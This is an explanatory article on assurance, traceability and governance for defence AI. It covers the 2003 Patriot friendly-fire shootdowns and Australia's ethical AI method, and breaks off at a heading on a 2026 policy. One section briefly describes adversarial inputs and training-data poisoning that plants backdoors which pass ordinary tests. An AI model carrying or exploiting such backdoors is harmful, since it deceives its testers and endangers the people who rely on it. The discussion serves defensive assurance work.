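# Assurance frameworks for defence AI and their links to trust, traceability and governance

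## What assurance is and why machine learning makes it harder

Assurance is the work of giving people good grounds for confidence in a system before they rely on it, and keeping those grounds sound for as long as they use it. Engineers practise it on aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices. Armed forces now need it for artificial intelligence (AI), which includes software that picks out objects in surveillance imagery, suggests courses of action to a headquarters, plans supply runs or steers an uncrewed vehicle. Commanders and operators want this confidence because they have to use the systems, as do ministers and the public because the armed forces act in their name.

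*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. This definition covers only the defined scope and allows some risk, but it rules out a system that is safe because it does nothing useful. The international standard on the subject, which the security firm NCC Group (2026) quotes in lecture slides, adds that assurance is always about a claim, such as that a drone flies home when it loses its radio link, and not about the drone as a whole.

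Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the research laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), describes assurance as a compelling case that a system is trustworthy. Such a case is not a guarantee. The guide warns that with too little assurance, forces may field a system while it is still unsafe, or hold back a good one and lose the benefit. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on responsible AI, repeats the warning.

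People in the field do not yet share a vocabulary. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, want a common one for military AI across services, agencies and countries. Terms differ even within one department. Safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps, as Kapusta and colleagues point out, while cyber specialists talk about threats and exploits, and lawyers talk about compliance with directives.

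### Testing, certification and compliance

Much of the evidence for assurance comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A test checks a single function against a pass mark. An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the user's need. A system can pass verification but fail validation, for example if the contract specifies software that finds vehicles in daylight and the regiment that needs it moves at night.

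Test results do not determine how much error or variation is tolerable, or who should decide. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports a civilian experiment in which eight configurations of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Their accuracy, measured against human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. On 191 questions, all eight agreed on a label but the human coders chose a different one, so agreement among the configurations did not prove a label correct. Leaving out the questions on which the configurations disagreed raised the main configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, so the higher figure, though correct, would by itself give a poor idea of the system.

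Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets a published standard. It often draws on assurance. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of assurance arguments, notes that regulators promote them as support for certification. But a certificate is useful only to the extent that the standard suits the system. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that existing safety certification frameworks suit deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and do not account for the ways AI components fail.

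Compliance means following the applicable rules. A team can do that and still produce a bad product, which is why Dstl separates two sources of confidence. Process evidence concerns how people built the system, including their methods, their quality checks and the supplier's track record. Product evidence concerns the finished item and comes mostly from TEVV. A good assurance argument normally needs both. The rules may also leave a lot undecided. The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), its directive on military AI, does not list permitted systems, on the grounds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does.

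### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a stated claim about a system is true. An invented example, for software that finds armoured vehicles in pictures from a reconnaissance drone, fits in three lines:

- Claim: in daylight, over open country, version 3 of the detector misses fewer than one armoured vehicle in twenty.
- Argument: an independent team ran a trial with the same camera, over the same kind of country and in the same range of weather that the regiment will meet, so the miss rate in the trial is a fair guide to the miss rate in use.
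- Evidence: in the trial, version 3 missed 61 of 2,000 vehicles, or about 3%.

A bare test report has the third line and sometimes the first. It omits the middle line, where most problems go unnoticed. The 3% may be accurate and the claim still false, for instance if every vehicle in the trial stood in the open and the enemy parks under trees.

Real cases are much bigger and form a hierarchy in which lower claims, once established, serve as evidence for higher ones. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on a computer replica of British airspace, also lists separately the context that limits the argument and the assumptions on which it rests. Reviewers can challenge an assumption once it is written down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other AI with a physical body, proposes that the top claim name the exact versions of the system and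 the model, the operating conditions and the people with authority over the system. It also proposes that the case state which changes require new validation. The same paper warns against pooling evidence without asking whether the pieces share a weakness. Ten tests on pictures from one firing range, for instance, could all miss the same fault, so they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

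People who want a system fielded may fill its assurance case with favourable evidence. Dstl's guide therefore recommends also looking for negative evidence by trying to make the system misbehave. It suggests that a team that finds none probably did not search hard enough.

### Trust, trustworthiness and two kinds of record

Trust is a person's or institution's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify that reliance. Either can exist without the other. One operator may rely on a poor detector because it has been right all week, while another may switch off a good one after a single mistake. A force should want calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how well the system performs in the conditions at hand. If a detector works well at noon over farmland but poorly at dusk in a forest, operators should rely on it heavily in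 the first setting and very little in the second. The MOD directive treats this as a matter of training and calls for users to practise on difficult cases that make them revert to other ways of working. It also says that trust does not mean handing over control.

Assurance is more safely defined as *grounds* for confidence than as confidence itself, though the two are easily confused. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. That definition depends on what stakeholders believe, so a system could count as assured even if the case they accepted was bad.

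Traceability also has two meanings. Requirements traceability consists of documented two-way links between each requirement and the design, code, data and tests that meet it. It lets an engineer look up which trial showed that version 3 meets the limit on missed vehicles, and which pictures were used to train it. Decision traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what the system and the people did, on what information, and who decided. It lets an investigator find out what the detector marked on a particular morning, what the operator saw on the screen and who gave the order. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that AI agents leave behind, places assurance cases at the level of a system's general properties and evidence about individual decisions one layer deeper. A detector with an excellent assurance case may therefore leave no usable record of what happened on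 a particular morning. Recording has to be built into the system, and Dstl places it in the parts that feed the algorithm its inputs and receive its outputs.

### How the parts depend on one another

Requirements traceability links the evidence from the version 3 trial to that version and its training data, so that nobody presents it in support of version 4. Decision traceability links the detector to what its users did with it, which is how the force learns whether the 3% from the trial holds in the field.

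The missed 3% of vehicles are a residual risk, the risk left once controls are in place, and a named person must decide whether to accept it. Governance, the assignment of authority, responsibility and approval for a system across its life, determines who that person is. They need not be a technical expert. The senior officers who answer for responsible AI in each part of the MOD have to make sure that the right people develop, test and certify systems, rather than doing so themselves, and that problems reach someone with the power to act.

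Audit is the examination of records and evidence by someone who did not produce them. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits the Pentagon from outside, most recently in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Auditors cannot check a decision that nobody recorded, and they can find thorough records of a poor system. As Yorke argues in the civilian setting, having governance requirements does not establish that outputs are dependable or that the checks work.

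An operator's trust in the detector is justified only if the earlier steps remain valid, and a small lapse can invalidate them. If the contractor retrains the model to cope with snow and nobody updates the records, the trial results and the officer's acceptance of the risk apply only to the old version. This can happen without any dishonesty, and the operator has no way of knowing that anything is wrong.

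### What changes when a system learns from data

In machine learning, programmers supply examples and a training procedure instead of writing out the behaviour they want. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the model, until its outputs match the examples well enough. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) write in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that engineers must close gaps before systems built this way reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems.

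One difficulty is that learned models lack a detailed specification. In conventional software, engineers break a general requirement down into detailed ones until each corresponds to some piece of code that they can read and test. Dstl explains that with a learned model, the training data takes over part of that role and expresses the requirement imprecisely, for example through a set of pictures labelled as cats. No line of code defines what a tank looks like, so engineers have none to inspect, and the MOD directive accepts that requirements traceability often breaks here. Learned models are also harder to repair. A programmer can usually find the fault when ordinary software fails a test, but it may be unclear what to change when a model fails. The directive therefore relies mainly on TEVV, because testers can measure the system's overall performance and risk even if no one can explain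 an individual output. That is reasonable, but the assurance then depends on whether the tests resemble the conditions of use.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a system's makers designed it and in which they have shown that it works acceptably. The directive states that AI may make errors inside its ODD and cannot be expected to be reliable outside it. A learned model will often return an answer for an input it is not fit to handle, and the answer may not reveal the problem. Dstl therefore divides the possible inputs into nested groups. The widest contains everything the software can accept, most of it meaningless. Within it is the operational domain, the inputs that the system should expect in use, including those from broken equipment, such as a faulty camera, and those crafted by an attacker. Testing only on clean pictures from a working camera covers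 a small part of the operational domain. The system can monitor for unusual inputs, but Dstl acknowledges that it can be hard to judge how far an input may differ from the training examples before the model becomes unsafe to use.

Learned behaviour can also change. Retraining a model on new examples can make it worse at things it used to do well, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting, so the MOD requires tests of old and new behaviour after every update. A model that is not retrained can also perform worse as the world around it changes. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Hardware also matters because the smaller computer on board a vehicle may represent numbers less precisely than the one on which the developers trained the model. Dstl advises retesting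 whenever the data, algorithm or hardware changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) traces the difficulty to the assurance case itself, which traditionally assumes that the product is fairly stable, that the evidence is fairly stable and that people are in charge of each change. AI upsets all three assumptions. The paper still counts assurance cases among the most important tools, provided that people keep them up to date.

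Finally, some people will try to cause errors. They can alter an input so slightly that a human sees no difference but the model gives the wrong answer. They can also tamper with the training data, and Dstl notes that changing a small amount is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour only in special circumstances. An ordinary test set is unlikely to include those circumstances, so the model can pass every test. Separate reviews may miss such attacks even when each team does its job properly. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that checks a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanics, and both are satisfied although neither has considered whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

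### What military use adds

Realistic data is scarce in defence because wars are rare, enemies hide their equipment, and some situations are too dangerous or expensive to stage. This scarcity matters because showing that a system is reliable can take thousands of trials. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand engagements, testers need that chance to be below 5% at *p* = 0.001, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total. The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble real engagements, including an enemy who adapts.

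Simulation can supply enough test cases, but the simulation itself then needs assurance. The MOD directive notes that a model may pick up on different features of artificial data than a person would, so a scene that looks convincing to the tester may still be a poor test.

Secrecy limits who can examine a defence AI system. A model trained on classified data takes on at least the same classification, which excludes many outside specialists. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, and heard that classification makes it hard even to tell an outside firm what needs checking. Some interviewees described AI assurance in British defence as "nascent" and "not mature". The sample is small, but several interviewees were describing their own side.

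Errors also differ in their consequences. A wrong label on a vehicle may get its occupants killed, whereas a wrong label on a parliamentary question can be corrected later. Errors can be dangerous even when the software only advises. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options for a person who takes the decision, and the MOD directive raises the concern that a believable error from such a system may lead its operator to make a bad decision.

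Dstl ties the amount of assurance needed to risk and exposure, so thousands of systems in service for years need far more than a handful used for a week. In 2021, however, it said that the general question of how much assurance is enough was unanswered. Where a team cannot make a convincing case for a learned component, it can surround the component with conventional software that catches bad outputs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for this kind of safety monitor under contract to Dstl. The team still needs confidence in the AI, because a vehicle that keeps stopping for safety is of little use. According to the MOD directive, the difficulty of assuring the system is itself too great a risk in some applications, and the force must not adopt AI for them.

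Five questions help to judge whether confidence in a particular system was justified, before or after something goes wrong:

- What did people claim about it? "It works" is too vague to test. A useful claim names a version, a task and a set of conditions.
- What evidence supported the claim, and did it come from conditions like those of actual use?
- What did anyone record, both about how the system came to be and about the decisions that people took with it?
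- Who answered for it? This means a person with the authority to accept the remaining risk and to withdraw the system.
- Who could check? The builder and the buyer both have reasons to be satisfied, so it matters whether anyone else had the access and the skill to disagree.

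## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Programmers wrote the rules that Patriot's computer used to sort radar tracks into aircraft and types of missile, and the system did not use machine learning. Several official bodies investigated the losses and published at least a summary.

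A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), an officer identifies each track and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant helps with the track information and fires the missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

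*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought the mode was poorly suited to crowded airspace at lower altitudes. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use it, but in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched it on against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step of the engagement.

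By 2003, Patriot's main role was missile defence. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in Britain), a Patriot missile shot down ZG710, the second of two RAF Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a raid on Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and Dave Rhys Williams. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry.

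Friendly aircraft identify themselves through a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or another aircraft sends a signal, and the aircraft's equipment replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted form, Mode 4. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 on the Tornado ZG710 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. On the way home, the Tornado's crew noted that the IFF switches were set correctly.

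Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent without giving an IFF reply. The battery's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them.

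The battery interrogated the track in Mode 4 and got no answer. It could not try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link to battalion headquarters, only a voice radio relay through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that the link would normally have carried set-up information such as the codes, as well as identifications from other sensors. McCarthy also judges that the relay was too slow to resolve the track's identity in time.

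The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. Neither document explains how the interval was measured, and the two figures may count from different starting points. The British figure is probably more reliable, since the board had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

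### What the inquiries into the Tornado found

The board named eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: the broad criteria, rules of engagement that did not protect friendly aircraft from a wrong classification, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and the missing Mode 1 codes. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, flight routes planned without accounting for the batteries' positions and range, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

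The board inferred that the IFF had failed. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. It found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for flying with a failed IFF, but a crew who did not know about the failure had no reason to use them.

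US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that the British coroner, Andrew Walker, criticised the siting of the battery near a busy flight path and said that its crew had inadequate training. The RAF board had called the crew fully trained. Both descriptions can be true, because the training covered generic threats and did not concentrate on spotting false alarms.

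Britain could fix only its own part of the problem. The board called for research into how the Tornado's IFF failed and for closer coordination over airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. The board thought Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter but had no authority over an American weapon, so it sent its report to the US investigators and asked British liaison officers to follow up.

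### The loss of the F/A-18

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he flew back towards his carrier, killing him.

There are two accounts of how the Navy jet was shot down. In Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air-defence command centre, which marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and decided it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

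In Hawley's account, nobody meant to fire. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put launchers on standby so that people could check again before firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. The system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile switched on its own seeker near the expected target and picked up White's jet.

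The accounts disagree about whether the batteries were tracking the jet or a phantom, and whether anyone ordered a launch. Central Command's summary does not explain why the operators mistook a plane for a missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary says that soldiers violated standard launch procedures but gives no detail. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. On the public record, decision traceability fails at the most important point, the order to fire.

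### What the Defense Science Board recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, in which Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, certainly stopping eight and probably the ninth. It was less sure about the friendly-fire incidents, writing that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Its full report is classified.

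The public summary identifies three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share information well, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine ballistic missile engagements amid some 41,000 coalition sorties.

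The panel wanted a repaired Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control over firing, with new software, displays and training to support it. In unclassified extracts from the full report, which Hawley quotes, the panel called for practice on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley recommended new tests of how well crews catch Patriot's mistakes, which neither the panel's summary nor the British one did. Hawley also argued that the Army should test the soldiers and the equipment as one system.

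### Automation bias in the control van

Automation bias is over-reliance on automation, in which people monitor a system less closely and tend to do what it recommends. The situation of the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado shows how easily this can happen. Their screen displayed a conclusion, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They also knew that a real missile might kill them if they doubted it, while trusting a false one would kill people in an aircraft that the screen did not show.

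The IFF check was weaker than it looked because an aircraft with a dead power supply, like a missile, does not reply. The computer had also already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile, so the missing reply could not independently confirm the computer's classification.

The crew also had no good way to judge how often such an alarm would be false. US Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the war, so the two shootdowns made up 18% of their engagements, even though they amounted to only one error per 20,500 sorties across 41,000 sorties. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, and at that ratio even rare mistakes become a large share of the shots. With nine real missiles, keeping wrong shots to 1% of the total would have meant hitting no more than one friendly flight in about 450,000. To show that by trial, at the 95% confidence used in the earlier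 example, testers would need some 1.35 million friendly flights without an error. Such a trial was impractical, so protection had to come from outside the classification software, for instance from safe corridors or from a crew able to question the symbol.

The odds were probably worse for anti-radiation missiles. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Central Command listed the weapons Iraq had fired as two types of ballistic missile, some rockets and one cruise missile. If the list was complete, every anti-radiation missile alarm of the war was false.

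### Operator error or institutional failure

The case against the operators is that they failed to check the system, which made human oversight of little value. They had a minute to respond in the Tornado incident, and a short delay after the symbol appeared would probably have saved the aircraft. By the second incident, the crews knew that Patriot had killed two friendly airmen. Central Command found breaches of procedure in that incident, and the Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort after launch. Major General Michael Vane, who then headed the Army's air-defence centre, spoke of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation".

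However, the Army had good reason to expect such errors and did not prepare its crews for them. A military spokesperson told Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and had made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another in April 2002. Hawley found that operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks, but the information did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would make up for the weakness and never tested whether they could. Its board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, called Patriot "too lethal" a weapon to give to crews with so little training.

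Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the shootdowns vindicated him. He also thought the reprimand was unfair and suspected hindsight bias, since the clues are easier to read for a board that knows the target was a friendly jet. But other sources support his main point. The exercise results came from a military spokesperson, and the Defense Science Board independently found that operators had learned to trust the software and that Mode 4's failings were already known.

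The institutional explanation is much stronger for the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot crew relied too heavily on the computer, but they had been instructed to and lacked the facts they needed to calibrate their trust in it. The Army had evidence of misclassification when it fielded Patriot but did not act on it. It also had no evidence that a crew could catch the error in a minute or less. The F/A-18 shootdown is harder to judge. The operators carry more of the blame if the centre knowingly ordered a launch than if a badly designed standby arrangement caused an order to prepare to result in a launch.

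CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also attributes the problem largely to the organisation. It compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS air-defence system and treats training, processes and policies as the factors that shape automation bias. The Navy had its own failure in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a mixture of causes, some of them systemic.

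### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, first responded by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction did no harm. It could have done great harm in a mass attack, and Hawley still accepts a high level of automation for that case.

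Later the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated operation. Instructors began teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications, and courses included incidents like those of 2003. But training did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts.

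In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. Simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley writes, and many of the same human errors reappeared. The request to release the software to units mostly left those problems out.

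## Australia's ethical AI method and its 2026 defence policy

US Army tests had shown that Patriot's computer misclassified tracks, but the results did not reach the crews' training. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Australian researchers Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) proposed documents that would assign each risk of this kind an owner while engineers were still designing a system. They based the proposal on a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The organisers were the air force, a research centre for autonomous systems, and the Defence Science and Technology Group, the defence department's research arm. The 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boeing, Thales and several universities.

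Participants posted propositions about military AI on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. Only 56 people used the platform, producing 84 propositions and 227 pieces of evidence ranging from peer-reviewed papers to Wikipedia articles. The organisers kept a proposition only if more than 80% of voters agreed with it and it had attracted enough contributors and well-rated evidence. This filter removed the propositions that divided participants, which are probably the ones on which a project manager most needs guidance. The organisers then consulted defence officials and compared the results with existing frameworks, including the Pentagon's ethical principles.

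The method never became official policy. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it in February 2021 and presented the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy and doctrine. According to its cover, the report does not represent an official position. Later in 2021, Devitt and Copeland (2022) confirmed in a draft of their chapter, *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, that Australia had still not adopted an AI governance framework for defence.

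### Five questions

The method groups its 20 topics under five headings, which it calls facets, and puts a question under each:

- Responsibility: who answers for what an AI system does?
- Governance: how do people keep it under control?
- Trust: what would justify relying on it?
- Law: how can a force use it without breaking the law?
- Traceability: what record is there of its actions?

Australia's ethical AI method uses questions rather than principles because participants had noted that existing ethical principles could contradict one another and needed a clear method to have any effect.

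Under responsibility, the report warns about "moral crumple zones", arrangements in which the blame for an accident falls on the operator rather than the wider system of control. Hawley made a similar complaint about the recommended reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown. Under law, participants suggested AI that recognises a red cross or a sign of surrender, which might prevent some mistaken attacks on hospitals. The report adds that an enemy could disguise its vehicles with such symbols to fool the software, which would be perfidy under the laws of war.

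### Control, trust and records

For governance, Devitt and colleagues borrow a scheme that Australia presented in 2019 at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. It spreads control of a weapon over nine stages:

1. Legal and policy framework
2. Design and development
3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
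8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

On this view, people can control a weapon without approving every shot, because they also control it when they set its criteria, test it, choose where to send it and review what it did. But the nine stages give people control only if those at each stage learn about the faults that others have found, which did not happen with Patriot.

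The method also covers how an operator can tell when to doubt a system. A detector may report 94% confidence that an object is a tank, but that figure typically compares "tank" only with the model's other labels. It can be high for a combine harvester if the training data included no harvesters. The report therefore calls for a second measure, of whether the object belongs to any class in the model, because the usual confidence score cannot show this. Participants thought that the meaning and use of such scores needed more research.

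The authors' model of trust has two components. Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience, and integrity consists of motives, honesty and character. People can rely on one without the other. For example, they follow Google Maps because it is good at mapping, even if they suspect Google of misusing what it knows about them. A soldier can even rely on an enemy drone to keep to its known flight path.

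Software has no motives or character, and the authors accept that an AI system has no integrity of its own. Its integrity has to come from the people who build and field it, for example from a supplier that reports bad test results. The division roughly matches Dstl's distinction between evidence about the product and evidence about the process, but it is less useful for assurance because the authors do not explain how to measure a supplier's honesty. They present the model as a way to interpret the workshop's results and do not claim it is definitive.

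The traceability section is mostly about decisions. Participants wanted organisations to be able to "rewind" the decision process after a bad outcome to find out what happened. The authors want Defence (the Australian term for the department and the armed forces together) to record each system's data, training, theoretical basis, decision-making models and actions. They also want those records to be open to audit by the appropriate levels of government and, in suitable cases, by the public. Australian archives law already requires departments to keep records of certain decisions, and the authors think this probably covers decisions by AI.

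Such a record might have shown whether anyone ordered the launch that killed Lieutenant White. It might also have shown that people acted sensibly, since, as the report notes, a defensible decision made under uncertainty can still end badly. The report does not settle whether the developer, the user or the system itself must supply the evidence. It also lets the organisation that buys or certifies a system decide how much explanation to require, so a buyer in a hurry could accept very little explanation.

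### The three tools

The simplest tool is a checklist, which has no pass mark. A project team uses it to describe the military setting, the decisions the AI will support, how the AI will work with its operators, and how the team will guard against misuse. The team also names its ethical framework, brings in experts, and uses suitable verification and validation.

The ethical risk matrix is a table with a row for each project activity. The invented row below, set out vertically, is for the drone detector from the earlier example. In this scenario, the enemy builds its ambulances and troop carriers on the same armoured hull.

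| Column in the matrix | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Prepare the vehicle detector for use by the regiment |
| Ethical issue | Law, protected symbols: the detector may mark ambulances as fighting vehicles |
| Risk | High |
| Actions | Retrain the detector with pictures of ambulances, then test the new version on ambulances it has not seen |
| Timeline | Second and third quarters |
| Outcome | The new version marks fewer than 1% of ambulances as fighting vehicles |
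| Assignee | The contractor's test manager, by name |
| Status | 50% complete |

The row turns a general worry into a task with a named owner and a deadline. But the matrix has no column for evidence, so the team would need to add a reference to the trial report. The "50% complete" entry describes the test manager's progress, not the detector's error rate. By the formula used earlier, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a mistake. Pictures of 299 different ambulances might be enough, whereas 299 frames of one parked ambulance would not be independent. After the retraining, the team would also have to repeat the original trial on armoured vehicles.

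The matrix also has nowhere to record who accepts the residual risk. The test manager is responsible for the testing, but an officer with authority over the detector's use should decide whether an error rate just under 1% is tolerable.

The risk column covers only the risk to the project's objectives if nobody deals with the issue. In the method's completed example on bias, the expected outcome is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more "stakeholder buy-in". A team could follow these instructions and rate the danger to ambulance crews as low because it did not threaten the schedule.

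For projects above an unspecified level of ethical risk, the contractor would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). Under the draft template, the contractor must schedule legal and ethical tests at design milestones, explain how it will supervise subcontractors, and describe its methods for answering the five questions. It must also include a table linking each requirement in the template to the part of the plan that meets it, a small example of requirements traceability. A LEAPP records the contractor's intentions, and the evidence would come later from the verification and validation it schedules.

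Devitt and Copeland quote an outside analyst, Lockman, who rated this arrangement among the most concrete steps US allies had taken to put AI ethics into practice in defence. Lockman's argument was partly commercial. Contractors have a reason to take the plan seriously because a legal or ethical risk they overlook early may delay or compromise the sale later.

Devitt and Copeland report that the company Athena AI adopted the method. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) applied it in a case study of an autonomous system in *A method for ethical AI in Defence*. Devitt and Scholz, who co-wrote the method, also worked on that study. In the Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence Applied to an Envisioned Tactical...*, government and university researchers tried it on an imagined command system. Case studies like these can show that informed people are able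 to apply the method, but not whether projects that use it are safer than others.

### Article 36 weapons reviews

The LEAPP was also meant to help Australia meet an existing legal duty. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

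Lawyers cannot review a weapon that uses a learned system without evidence from engineers. Devitt and Copeland write that a thorough review requires operators to understand an autonomous weapon's functions and limits and the likely consequences of using it. Users must be reasonably confident about how it will operate before they deploy it. If the vehicle detector chose targets for a weapon, its engineers would have to report how often it mistook ambulances, lorries and tractors for tanks in each kind of terrain and light. An average accuracy figure would not be enough, since a weapon that is lawful to use in empty desert may be unlawful to use in a town. The operational design domain therefore matters legally as well as technically, because it shows which circumstances the evidence covers.

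Devitt and colleagues expect some AI to be hard to review. Conventional testers list the conditions they anticipate and the response they want in each, but for AI the list would be impossibly long. Their example is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play games without being programmed with the rules.

Internationally, Australia has argued that existing law, including the duty to review weapons, makes a specific ban on autonomous weapons unnecessary for now. This position depends heavily on how well each state reviews its own weapons. In 2015, a Senate committee was not convinced that existing law and arms control agreements should be the only controls, and recommended that Australia support international efforts to regulate these weapons.

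### The March 2026 policy

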